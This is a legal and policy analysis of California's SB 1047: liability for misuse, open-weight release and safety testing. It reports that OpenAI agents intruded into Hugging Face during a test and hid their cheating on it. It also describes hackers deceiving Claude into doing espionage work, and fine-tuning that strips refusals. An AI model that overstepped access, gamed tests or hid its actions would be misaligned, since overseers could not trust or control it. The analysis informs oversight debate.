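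The lawsuit closest to SB 1047's concerns does not rest on negligence. On 29 September 2026, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over its models' intrusion into Hugging Face in July. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that the suit relies on California's computer-access law and seeks no money, only an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

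| Case | Negligence claim? | Other legal basis | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Yes | Product liability, deceptive practices and others | Most claims survived in May 2025; agreement to settle in January 2026 |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | Yes | Product liability, unfair competition | Joined with similar suits in February 2026 |
| *Lyons v. OpenAI* | Yes | Product liability, unfair competition | Judge refused to pause it in April 2026 |
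| *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* | Yes | Product liability | Temporary order in April 2026 |
| Suit over the Hugging Face intrusion | No | Computer-access law | Filed in September 2026 |

A negligence claim over the intrusion is easy to imagine. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues described a company whose model writes a computer worm during testing. The worm escapes through a flaw in the company's containment and damages machines around the world. They thought the company might well be liable for careless development. The events of July 2026 were similar, except that the known harm was to another company's systems. Hugging Face would be the natural plaintiff, but it would have to show a kind of damage that negligence law compensates. An advocacy group that lost nothing in the intrusion could not easily show that.

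The suits confirm part of what supporters said in 2024, since at least one court has found that existing law can impose a duty of care on a chatbot company. But the negligence suits concern injuries to individuals, and none has yet shown what precautions a jury would expect a developer to take against a catastrophe.

### The Senate hearing of September 2026

The day after the Hugging Face suit, a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI agents. Its chairman, Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, asked why developers should not be liable when their systems cause damage. "If you break it, you pay for it," he said, calling this a standard doctrine of American law. Taken literally, that is strict liability, which American law reserves for special cases. The standard doctrine is negligence, under which people pay for damage they cause only if they were careless.

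Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, testified that victims might already be able to use state negligence and product liability law, as well as laws against unfair or deceptive practices. He still wanted a clearer statute, and told Liu that without one there would be "a lot of confusing case law". He urged senators to consider strict liability for AI agents that cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure, a heavier liability than SB 1047 proposed.

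Ohm also pointed out that criminal laws often depend on a person's intent, which is hard to apply when an AI system acts by itself. Negligence law avoids that difficulty because a company can be careless without intending anything. At the hearing, Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave the kind of testimony a court might weigh. He said that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the test and that roughly 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. They had also spent days trying to hide that they were cheating on the test. A jury would have to decide whether a reasonably careful developer would have noticed.

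Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that many such incidents never become public. Neither negligence nor strict liability solves that problem, because people can't sue over an intrusion they don't know about.

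## Who should answer when a user misuses a model

Many of the disasters that SB 1047 addressed would start with a crime, such as a terrorist releasing a pathogen or a hacker attacking the power grid. Nobody disputed that the criminal should be held responsible, but the two sides disagreed about whether a careless developer should be too. Both argued mainly by comparing AI models with older products.

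### Motors, knives and cars

Ng's example was the electric motor, which can go into "a blender, electric vehicle, dialysis machine, or guided bomb". He wrote in Time that making the motor's manufacturer liable for the bomb "puts them in an impossible situation". He added that computer and pencil manufacturers cannot guarantee that nobody will use their products to hack into a bank or write illegal speech. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, he predicted that motor makers facing such liability would close or make motors too small to be useful.

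Other opponents compared AI to different products. Sebastian Thrun, who founded Google's self-driving car project, likened it to a kitchen knife, which can cut an onion or stab a person. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, he thought governments should not "put an off-switch on the kitchen knife" but should try to stop people misusing it. Midha likened the June version of the bill to making car manufacturers liable for "every accident caused by a driver who's modified their car", and wanted "zero liability at the model layer". Android Central's *California's bizarre proposed AI regulations would make things worse, not better* compared blaming Google or Meta for misuse with blaming the gun maker Smith & Wesson for what its customers do.

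Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* that the computing industry would be worse today if a similar law had governed early computers. He conceded that such a loss might be worth accepting if AI became dangerous enough.

Several of these comparisons argue against a standard that the final bill did not contain. Ng wrote about what a provider can "guarantee", and Lofgren and seven other members of Congress told Newsom that nobody could reasonably expect developers to "completely control" how people use their models. The final bill required reasonable care, which, as Accountable AI points out, does not mean guaranteeing safety or taking every conceivable precaution. A motor maker has no sensible precaution to take against its motors being used in bombs, so it could meet a duty of reasonable care by doing nothing. Ng's analogy is a good argument against holding developers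 liable for all misuse, but it works against SB 1047 only if AI developers are as unable to prevent misuse as motor makers are.

### What a developer cannot see

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists whom Ng cited, gave the best reason to think that developers often can't prevent misuse. In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI Snake Oil in March 2024, they argue that whether a request is dangerous usually depends on facts outside it. A phishing email, which tricks people into opening a harmful link or file, may look like an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The model is not given the link or file, so it could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

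Narayanan and Kapoor find the same problem in biology, where most of the questions a bioterrorist would ask are about bioengineering in general, and in disinformation, where someone can put a model's accurate summary of a news story in a misleading context. Training a model to refuse more requests would therefore turn away honest users and still miss many criminals.

Narayanan and Kapoor still thought developers should have some responsibility for misuse. A company that hosts a model can review hundreds of requests from one account, which reveal much more about a user's purpose than a single request does. Narayanan and Kapoor proposed that anyone hosting a model should have to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. They cited the "least cost avoider" principle, which places responsibility on whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. They also thought that developers should,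 morally, bear some of the costs of misuse, since developers profit from the beneficial uses.

Narayanan and Kapoor's advice on testing is also closer to the bill than Ng's use of their essay suggests. They wanted outsiders to lead the testing because a developer that discovers a dangerous use it cannot prevent has to admit that it is knowingly releasing a model with that danger, which gives it a reason not to look. SB 1047 left testing to the developer, but its record-keeping rule would have let outsiders repeat the tests.

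Developers can also obtain some of the missing context. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes a system that sorts a model's answer into a risk category, then checks whether the user has the verification that category requires, such as proof of working at a research institution. A virologist could then get an answer that an anonymous user could not. Anthropic already does something similar by offering the less restricted form of its strongest model only to approved organisations. This is only a partial solution, because criminals can steal a virologist's password, but a motor maker has no similar way to check its users. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, sensibly concludes that some precautions belong in the model and others in the system around it.

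### Explosives, medicines and aircraft

Supporters compared AI with products that governments already regulate. In *The misguided backlash against California's SB-1047*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus chose explosives, which also have good and bad uses. Their makers must follow rules on manufacture, distribution, buyers and reporting. Marcus added drugs, aviation and cars in an open letter to the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who opposed the bill. Piper (2024), a journalist at Vox, suggested to Wiener that critics misunderstood tort law when they compared the bill to making engine makers liable for car accidents. Wiener replied that engine makers are already liable if they were negligent and the engine's design contributed to the crash.

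Wiener's reply misses Ng's point, because an engine that causes a crash is defective, while a motor in a guided bomb works as it should. The San Francisco Chronicle (2024) reported a similar disagreement in which both sides used cars as the analogy. The technology expert Ahmed Banafa compared a harmful model to a defective car, for which the maker is liable, and Midha compared it to a car that the driver had modified. Drug trials and aircraft certification also mainly protect people who use the product as intended.

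Supporters could have chosen better examples from the same industries:

- **Cars:** in *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a federal appeal court held that car makers must take reasonable care to protect people in a crash. Nobody buys a car to crash it, but every maker knows that some will.
- **Medicines:** in 1982 someone put cyanide in Tylenol capsules in the Chicago area and killed seven people. Federal regulators then required tamper-resistant packaging, although the poisoner had caused the deaths.
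- **Aircraft:** after the attacks of 11 September 2001, victims' families sued Boeing, arguing that stronger cockpit doors would have kept the hijackers out. In 2003 a federal judge refused to dismiss the claims.

All three arguments were about a specific precaution against a danger the maker could foresee. Californians are still arguing about how far such duties extend. The International Center for Law & Economics filed a brief against an appeals court's ruling that truck makers owe a duty of care over safety systems the federal government has not required. The center warned that drivers who rely on automation may become complacent.

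### Comparing the tools

Five features explain most of the disagreement. The table applies them to the products above and to a hosted model, which runs on its developer's servers.

| Product | Is serious misuse foreseeable? | Can the maker prevent it cheaply? | Control after sale | Harm one user can do | Skill it replaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer or kitchen knife | Yes | No | None | A few victims | Very little |
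| Electric motor | Only in general | No | None | Depends on the finished machine | Little |
| Car | Yes | Hardly, if the driver means to kill | Little | Dozens of victims | Little |
| Packaged medicine | Yes | Partly, with sealed packaging | Recalls | Several victims | Little |
| Airliner | Yes | Partly, with stronger cockpit doors | Some, through maintenance rules | Thousands of victims | None, since it needs a pilot |
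| Explosives | Yes | Partly, by checking buyers | Very little | Hundreds of victims | Some |
| Hosted AI model | Yes | Partly, with filters, identity checks and monitoring | Nearly complete | Possibly thousands of victims | Much in hacking, less clear in biology |

The opponents' analogies fit a hammer well. Its maker knows that a few buyers will attack people with it, but cannot make a hammer that drives nails but can't break bones. The maker has no control over the hammer after the sale, and an attacker can hurt only a few people with it before someone intervenes.

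A hosted model differs from a knife or explosives most in the control its developer keeps. The developer can suspend a user's account in minutes, whereas the maker of Thrun's knife cannot disable it after the sale. Explosives are the closest match in the foreseeability and scale of harm, but a dynamite maker cannot watch how customers use the dynamite. A closer comparison overall would be a workshop that rents out powerful machines by the hour and records every job. Its owner could not know every customer's plans, but would look careless if someone built bombs there for weeks and nobody checked.

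Skill matters because it limits how many people can commit a crime. If 1,000 people want to carry out an attack and only ten know how, a tool that teaches another 90 raises the number of capable attackers from ten to 100. The 2026 biology trial found no clear sign that mid-2025 models gave beginners this kind of help, so the comparison with explosives is stronger for hacking than for pathogens.

Controlling how people use a model also has drawbacks. Monitoring means examining private conversations, and Lofgren and other members of Congress warned in their letter that certifying outcomes could undermine users' privacy. Filters can block legitimate research. A court would have to weigh both drawbacks in judging whether a developer took reasonable care.

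The table would look different for a model that anyone can download. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), from the research lab Answer.AI, criticises the bill for not defining the difference between releasing a model and deploying a system. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its control, so Ng's comparison of a model to a motor fits better.

### When the law holds someone responsible for another person's crime

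Under negligence law, a company can be responsible for harm that someone else's crime directly caused. Courts consider whether the crime was foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable company would have expected that kind of crime. They also consider whether it was an intervening cause, a later event that breaks the legal link between the company's carelessness and the harm. A deliberate crime often breaks that link, but usually not if the risk of that crime was what made the company's conduct careless. For example, a locksmith who gives a stranger the keys to someone's flat cannot avoid liability for a burglary just because the stranger committed it.

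Two California Supreme Court decisions show how much the danger of the tool matters. In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), a driver left the key in a parked car, and a thief took the car and injured someone. The court held that the driver was not liable. In *Richardson v. Ham* (1955), contractors left a bulldozer unlocked overnight. Young men who had been drinking started it, could not stop it and abandoned it still moving, and it injured people. The court held that the owners had a duty to guard against the misuse, since a runaway bulldozer can do enormous damage and they could have locked it.

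Even so, makers of dangerous materials have won important cases. Victims of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing sued companies over the fertiliser in the bomb. In 1998 a federal appeal court rejected the suit, ruling that the bombing was an intervening cause the companies could not have foreseen. Marcus's comparison with explosives is therefore good evidence that legislatures regulate dangerous materials, but weaker evidence that courts make manufacturers pay for terrorism.

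AI developers would find it harder to argue that they could not foresee misuse, since the leading companies test whether their models can help with these crimes and publish the results. A 2025 California law bars developers from blaming an autonomous AI, but they can still argue that a human criminal was the real cause.

Gun makers have a legal protection that AI developers lack. In 2005, after cities and shooting victims had filed many lawsuits, Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act. It bars most civil suits against gun makers and sellers over crimes that other people commit with their guns. It still allows some suits, including those against a seller who supplies a gun to someone likely to misuse it, or against a company that causes the harm by knowingly breaking a law on gun sales. In 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously relied on the Act to reject Mexico's suit against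 Smith & Wesson.

Supporters of SB 1047 can argue that if the makers of lawful tools were never liable for crimes committed with them, gun makers would not have needed the Act. Opponents can reply that courts had already dismissed many of the suits, and that Congress said the legal theories behind them had no foundation in the common law. But the Smith & Wesson comparison now depends on that statute, and Congress has not passed a similar one for AI. Calvin told 80,000 Hours that technology companies make a similar mistake when they generalise from Section 230, a federal law that shields websites from most liability for what their users post.

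Holding only the criminal liable can also leave victims with nothing, since hackers and terrorists are hard to find and rarely able to pay. Under a California rule from 1986, one of several wrongdoers can owe all of a victim's economic losses but only its own share of other losses, such as pain. Suppose an attack causes $400 million of medical costs and property damage and $100 million of pain and suffering, and a jury finds the hacker 90 percent at fault and a careless developer 10 percent. If the hacker disappears, the developer could owe the full $400 million plus $10 million for pain and suffering. Investors had good reason to fear misuse claims, but this rule applies to private lawsuits with or without SB 1047.

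### The bill's limits on responsibility for misuse

The bill did not define "materially enabled", its test for whether a model had contributed enough to a disaster. thezvi reads the phrase as requiring a significant contribution that made a real difference to the outcome. On that reading, a developer would not be responsible if a hacker used its model to correct the grammar of a ransom note, however much damage the attack did.

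thezvi goes too far in adding that the criminal must have had no other means. The bill's exclusion covered only harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. It therefore treated a model like a search engine when a criminal used it only to find such information. But the exclusion did not cover work that the model did itself. If a hacking method is in every textbook, a model that merely explains it adds no information, and the resulting harm would not count. If the model uses the method to attack 1,000 companies, the harm comes from its actions, and the exclusion would not apply. As models do more work on their own, this exclusion would protect developers less.

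The exclusion for models combined with other software would have covered a model that only translated the menus of a hacking program, but not one that chose the targets and ran the attacks.

The bill also left out most of the cases that Narayanan and Kapoor considered hardest. A cyberattack counted only if the model carried it out or gave precise instructions for it, so an innocent-looking email that a hacker later used for phishing probably would not have qualified. The bill did not list disinformation as a critical harm, though an extreme case might have fallen under the category for other harms of comparable severity. It did list biological weapons, and in those cases it is still difficult to tell a terrorist from a student.

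Even if a harm passed all these tests, the state would still have had to show that the developer had broken one of its duties, such as taking reasonable care. Terms of service that banned criminal use would not have been enough. Kohler quotes Bengio as calling such a ban "a trivial box-checking exercise".

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers it believed worked for the Chinese state had used its Claude model to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A small number of the intrusions succeeded. The company estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people made a few important decisions in each operation. The hackers had misled the model about the purpose of the work. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September, closed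 the accounts as it found them, and alerted victims and the authorities.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a situation in which the model lacked the context to recognise a crime, but the company, unlike a motor maker, could find the criminals by looking at how they used their accounts.

If SB 1047 had been in force, it might not have covered the model, since Kaplan's disclosure puts most Claude models released even a year later below 10^26 operations. Even if it had, the campaign would not have counted as a critical harm, because nobody reported any deaths or anything close to $500 million of damage.

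The state would have had a better case on causation. The model carried out most of the work, so it probably "materially enabled" the intrusions. Anthropic could have replied that a government with its own hackers could have done the same with more staff, which might matter on thezvi's reading. The exclusion for public information would not have helped Anthropic, because the model supplied labour as well as information. The hackers also used ordinary security software, but the model operated it, which looks like a material contribution.

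Anthropic might have had to report the campaign even though the harm was not critical. The bill would have required developers to report a critical failure of controls if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, and lawyers could argue about whether misleading the model caused such a failure. If it did, the Attorney General would have received a report within 72 hours, about two months before the public learned of the campaign.

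If the hackers had also shut down a payment network and caused $600 million of damage, the harm would have been large enough to count under the bill, and the main question would have been whether Anthropic had taken reasonable care. The state could have cited the intrusions that succeeded before anyone noticed, and Anthropic could have cited its monitoring and response. A court would have had to decide whether a reasonably careful developer would have caught the hackers sooner, and whether that would have prevented the shutdown.

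## What the bill would have meant for open-weight models

Anthropic could close the hackers' accounts in 2025 because Claude ran on the company's own servers. If it had published the model's weights, the hackers could have run their own copy without Anthropic seeing what they did. Most people in the 2024 debate called models that anyone can download "open source", though strictly that term also implies publishing the training code and data.

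A developer that publishes weights can no longer withdraw the model, see how people use it, or stop them from removing its safeguards. Removing safeguards is easy because models learn to refuse dangerous requests late in training, and a little more training can undo this. In *Badllama 3* (2024), Dmitrii Volkov of Palisade Research removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3 70B in 30 minutes on a single chip. Users can sometimes bypass a hosted model's safeguards too, but its developer can notice and fix the weakness.

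### What open release offers

The most common argument for open weights is that they promote competition. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who wrote in July 2024 that open release would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said that open weights let "more small players" bring their ideas to market. Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) warned that the bill would further concentrate the industry and make AI less safe.

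Researchers also need weights to study how a model works internally, because its answers alone reveal little about this. A coalition letter published by R Street, a Washington think tank, called open models essential to this work. *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, from the AI Alliance, a group that Meta and IBM launched, argued that outsiders who examine weights find flaws, and that fixing those flaws makes closed models safer too. Open weights also protect privacy by letting a hospital, for example, run a model on its own computers without sending patient records to another company.

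The bill threatened only some of these benefits. Training Llama 3.1 405B, the most powerful open-weight model when Meta released it in July 2024, took less than half of the 10^26 operations required for the bill to cover it. The R Street letter conceded that the bill would not ban any existing open model, though it predicted a "gradual legislated phasing out" near the frontier. Hospitals and many researchers can often manage with older models, but a startup competing with companies that sell the newest models would lose more.

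Understanding AI warned that the bill could split the market between strong closed models and much weaker open ones. It also said that cheaper training might keep most models below the $100 million threshold. The second forecast has held up better so far, since the final training run for DeepSeek's V3, an open-weight model, cost only about $5.6 million.

### The shutdown clause

Meta told Wiener in June 2024 that the bill placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Wiener replied that the bill did not ban open sourcing. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, warned that without open-source AI there would be "no academic research on large models" and AI startups would "just die" (Lovely 2024, *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*).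 His warning applies to SB 1047 only if the bill would have ended the release of open models.

Critics mainly blamed the requirement that developers be able to carry out a full shutdown. The AI Alliance objected in May that nobody can shut down copies that other people have downloaded, which was a good argument against the bill as it was then written. Even Accountable AI, which supported the bill and values open weights, agrees that the original wording was incompatible with open models.

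Wiener then narrowed the clause. According to the California State Assembly's June analysis, downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch", but its summary of the definition of shutdown still listed "a covered model" without specifying who had to control it. The final text resolved this by limiting shutdown to training, models and derivatives under the developer's control.

Wiener had already largely fixed the problem that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li raised when she criticised the bill in *Fortune* that August (Li, 2024). Li predicted that a kill switch would "devastate the open-source community" because programmers would fear that the software they built on might be deleted. She also warned of a "death knell" for academic AI, but conceded that academic models fell below the threshold. That concession leaves the argument that universities would suffer if companies stopped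 publishing their largest models.

As thezvi points out, the final clause would have given open-weight developers an exemption. A company hosting its model would have had to be able to turn off every copy in use, but one that had published its weights would have needed this ability only for its own copies.

Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who had signed the letter with Bengio and Hinton, argued that the bill would make open models more attractive. In *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*, Lessig (2024) compared the shutdown requirement to circuit breakers in an electrical grid. He reasoned that a company building on an unreasonably dangerous model could itself be sued, so it would prefer a model that someone could shut down.

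The comparison fails for a startup running its own copy, because Lessig also says, correctly, that the shutdown duty would not apply to that copy. The bill's other requirements support his argument better. A cautious customer, such as a bank, would learn much more about a model from a published safety plan, repeatable tests and a yearly audit than from its developer's promises. Lessig offers no evidence of how many customers would be reassured, but the benefit is plausible, and critics overlooked it.

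### Releasing a model whose safeguards come off

The harder requirement for open-weight developers was to consider how other people might modify the model. The text approved by the California Legislature required developers to explain in their safety protocol how their tests addressed "post-training modifications", which it defined to include removing safeguards. Before release, developers would have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives would cause a critical harm.

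Suppose Company E spends $300 million training a model with 2×10^26 operations. The model refuses to help attack a power grid, but after $1,000 of fine-tuning it gives skilled help. Company E wants to publish the weights.

| Duty | What E has to do | What changes if E publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Protect the weights from theft | Nothing before release; afterwards anyone can have them |
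| Full shutdown | Be able to stop training and its own copies | The duty does not reach downloaded copies |
| Testing | Test for critical harm, including after modification | E has to expect that someone will remove the refusals |
| Safeguards | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | E can no longer check users or monitor them |
| Traceability | Make the model's actions traceable, as far as reasonably possible | Users can remove markings and keep no logs |
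| Ban on unreasonable risk | Judge whether the remaining risk is reasonable | E cannot reverse a mistake |
| Incident reports | Report within 72 hours | Incidents involving only downloaded copies might not count |

The last row reflects a gap in the bill's text. Developers would have had to report incidents affecting the covered model or any derivatives they controlled, and the bill classed even an unmodified copy as a derivative. If a criminal used a downloaded copy in an attack, E could have argued that it didn't control that copy and so had nothing to report.

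Finding that the model could help with an attack would not by itself stop the release, because E would still have to decide whether the risk was unreasonable. The two sides read the bill differently on this point. Understanding AI concluded that, under the July version, the only way to comply might be to keep the weights private. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that result and told Understanding AI that if the bill stopped a release, "that's a sign that they should have been stopped."

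Understanding AI compared this with banning trucks because a few people turn them into bombs. It also doubted that a court would let Meta defend a release by pointing to the model's benefits, such as helping companies find weaknesses in their own systems. The August change to "reasonable care" strengthened that defence, because under that standard courts weigh the burdens of a precaution against the harm it prevents.

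The case for publishing the weights rests on benefits that E could not provide by hosting the model. Suppose publishing is worth $50 million a year more to startups and researchers than paid access, and a successful attack would do $10 billion of damage. Publishing is then worth the risk if it raises the yearly chance of such an attack by less than 0.5 percentage points ($50 million divided by $10 billion). If the attack would do $100 billion of damage, the limit falls to 0.05 points. Nobody can measure the change in risk so precisely, and E's lawyers would probably advise caution.

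E could also argue that its model gave criminals no abilities they didn't already have. Calvin explains that a developer would not be responsible for a modified model if the criminal "could have just as easily made a dangerous model from scratch." Few criminals can spend $300 million on training, so in practice a court would compare E's model with other models criminals could download. The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* predicts that judges would ask whether the criminal could have caused the harm anyway.

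Reasonable care could therefore permit E to publish a model with dangerous abilities if similar help was already available or the benefits were large. It seems unlikely to permit publishing the first model that gives real help with biological weapons if the model's refusals are the only safeguard. The court would also compare E's protocol with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and a company that hosts its model can list precautions that E has given up.

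As its critics said, the bill could have stopped some open releases, though not open release in general. In the letter from the House Science Committee Democrats, Lofgren cited federal advice to monitor open-weight models rather than restrict them. Lessig replied that nothing in the bill would "restrict access", which is true of models that pose a reasonable risk but not of those the bill would have banned from release.

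Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) said in a letter of 8 August that the bill needed significant improvement to avoid harming the open-source community. Wiener answered such concerns partly with the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). The bill also reserved one of the nine seats on its Board of Frontier Models for a member of the open-source community. Neither change removed E's difficulty, and the AI Alliance said after the amendments that its concerns remained.

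### A cheap fine-tune

Now suppose E publishes the model and someone spends $1 million fine-tuning a copy to make it better at hacking. The fine-tuner has spent far too little to count as a developer under the bill, though criminal and negligence law would still apply. Whether E would be responsible for the modified copy depends partly on the bill's badly drafted definition of a derivative.

Under the June version of the bill, any copy of a covered model fine-tuned with up to 3×10^25 operations was a derivative. The law firm Foley (2024) described the same rule in July. The August amendments added the $10 million threshold to two clauses. This exempts people who fine-tune cheaply from the clause on new covered models, but it also removes cheap fine-tunes from the clause on derivatives, which had previously covered them.

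The table compares the literal reading with the usual one, which ignores the $10 million condition for derivatives. Its figures are based on H100 chips at $2 an hour.

| What someone does to a copy of E's model | Literal reading | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Derivative | Derivative |
| Removes safeguards without fine-tuning | Derivative | Derivative |
| Spends $1 million fine-tuning it | Neither a derivative nor a covered model | Derivative |
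| Spends $15 million fine-tuning it | Derivative | Derivative |
| Spends $50 million fine-tuning it | New covered model | New covered model |

The literal reading has strange results. E would have duties for a copy whose safeguards someone had edited out by hand, but not for a copy made equally dangerous with $1,000 of fine-tuning. On these chips, the clause on fine-tuned derivatives would cover only jobs costing between $10 million and about $42 million, and hardly anyone was running jobs that large. The history of the clause and the instruction to construe the act liberally both support the usual reading. The section-by-section summary also defines a derivative as a copy or modified version. E could answer that a court should not impose penalties by ignoring words the legislature chose.

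The drafting error would have given E's lawyers an argument, but E could not safely have relied on it to ignore cheap fine-tuning. Even a court that read the clause literally might not have excused E, because the testing duty separately covered modifications, including fine-tuning. The Attorney General could also have argued that E's original model had "materially enabled" the harm, or that the modified copy was a derivative because someone had combined it with other software.

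In June, the Assembly committee had questioned whether any developer could guarantee a model's safety against so much fine-tuning. It cited OpenAI's statement that 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (pieces of text), can begin to change a model's behaviour. A leaked and possibly unreliable estimate put GPT-4's training data at 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as much. The final bill required reasonable care, not a guarantee, but that standard would have required more of developers if they had safeguards that could survive fine-tuning.

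### Safeguards that survive release

Researchers have tried to build such safeguards in two main ways. One is to train the model so that later fine-tuning doesn't remove its protections. In August 2024, Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues reported in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that their method withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. That December, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that small changes in how an attacker ran the fine-tuning could defeat such defences. A developer that relied on these defences when SB 1047 passed would have been depending on very new and fragile research.

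The other approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a project involving EleutherAI, which had criticised the bill. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out text related to biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as earlier defences could withstand. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, for example through a search tool.

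This is a large improvement, but the attack it withstood was cheap. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so training a model of this size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2×10^19 operations. An H100 at 40 percent utilisation does that in under nine hours, for about $17 at $2 an hour. The same attack on a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would cost about $1,000. An attacker might find it harder to collect 300 million tokens of useful text than to pay for the computing. The experiment also does not show whether filtering works as well in a model large enough for the bill to cover, since such a model might infer some of the missing facts.

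If SB 1047 had been in force, these results would have changed what E had to do. A developer that publishes weights without filtering out material on biological weapons would now find it harder to say that it took reasonable care, because filtering is a known precaution that does little harm to a model's useful abilities. Filtering would probably help less against hacking, which relies on general programming skill that a developer can't remove without making the model much less useful. E could filter carefully and still have a model that is very capable of hacking. It might first offer the model only to people who defend computer systems, then publish the weights after they had time to fix the flaws the model found.

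### Open models made in China

The Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek also publish the weights of their models. In 2024, critics warned that SB 1047 would hand America's lead in AI to China. Chinese companies have since taken the lead in open weights despite the veto, though the bill might have made this happen sooner.

SB 1047 had no special rule for foreign developers. Its definition of a developer would have included a Chinese company such as Moonshot, and Wiener maintained that the bill applied to anyone doing business in California. If one of Moonshot's models exceeded both thresholds, the Attorney General could have argued that the company had to meet all of the bill's requirements. Collecting a penalty from a company with no assets in the United States would have been difficult, because foreign courts rarely enforce another government's fines. A court order also could not have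 recalled copies of the model that people had already downloaded.

The state would have had more power over companies within its jurisdiction. A Californian company that spent enough on fine-tuning a covered Chinese model would have become a developer under the bill, and the operator of a local data centre would have had to identify a Chinese customer that rented enough computing to train such a model. But the bill placed no safety duties on a company that only hosted someone else's model. A later law could require hosts to monitor for misuse, as Narayanan and Kapoor proposed, though criminals could still run the model on their own machines.

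Foreign releases would also have weakened the bill's effect on Californian developers. The bill's exclusion for public information applied to any source "other than a covered model", so it would have included anything people could readily learn from a Chinese model that cost too little to train to count as covered. E could then have published a model that gave the same information, and would not have been responsible for the resulting harm. For abilities beyond providing information, such as carrying out an attack, E could still have argued that criminals had an equally good alternative.

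This would have been sensible if the Chinese model was really as capable, since stopping E's release would then protect almost nobody. It would also mean that a strict Californian rule would protect people only until a foreign developer caught up. Accountable AI opposes a ban on open models, partly because criminals would get them anyway. It points out that China already requires developers to test language models before deployment, and suggests that Chinese regulators might copy SB 1047. California could publish good tests and methods to encourage Chinese developers to take precautions, but it could hardly compel them to.

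## Whether safety testing was good enough to base duties on

Foreign developers would copy California's tests only if the tests were good, and Lofgren thought that no good tests existed. In a letter to Wiener on 7 August 2024, which the House Science Committee Democrats released, she wrote that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" and that its standards, benchmarks and evaluations were "significantly underdeveloped".

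Lofgren objected that developers had no standard tests for determining with confidence whether a model could cause a critical harm. Yet she read the bill as requiring companies to follow guidance that "does not yet exist" from industry and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. She urged the legislature to set the bill aside for further study.

Newsom similarly asked for "empirical evidence and science" in his veto message. He pointed to guidance on national security risks that the U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, was developing. Lofgren praised the veto and repeated that rules on AI risk should rest on "empirical data", according to the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024). Neither said how good the tests would have to be before a legislature could act.

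### A duty to consider guidance

Lofgren's reading is too strong for the bill the Legislature passed, which required developers only to "consider" industry best practices and applicable guidance from NIST, the institute, the state agency and similar bodies. A developer that read NIST's advice and had good reasons for doing something else would have complied.

In his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener pointed out that NIST had already published detailed draft guidance in July on managing the misuse of powerful models. He argued that a law referring to such standards could change with them, and that a legislature that waited for completely clear standards would never pass anything.

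Federal guidance would have had more force over auditors, because the state's binding audit rules would have had to be at least consistent with guidance from NIST and the U.S. AI Safety Institute. California would have been relying on an institute it did not control, and in 2025 the federal government renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Reasonable care also depends on what could be known at the time. A court judging a 2025 release would have asked what a careful developer could have discovered with the tests then available. If none of them could have revealed a danger, the developer would not have been careless to miss it. The duty to assess a model before release was stricter, since the bill did not limit it to reasonable care, but a developer could have assessed a model properly and still reached the wrong answer.

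Supporters can add that legal duties create demand for better tests. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company that delays a release for extra testing may lose customers to a less cautious competitor. If every large developer has to test, careful developers are at less of a disadvantage, and people who design good tests have more customers.

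### What an imperfect test is worth

This reply is less convincing about how developers would behave. A company that cannot tell which tests a court will accept can protect itself either by holding back models and blocking harmless uses, or by documenting many tests that it knows its model will pass.

An example with invented figures shows both problems. Suppose developers build 200 models, of which ten could really enable a critical harm.

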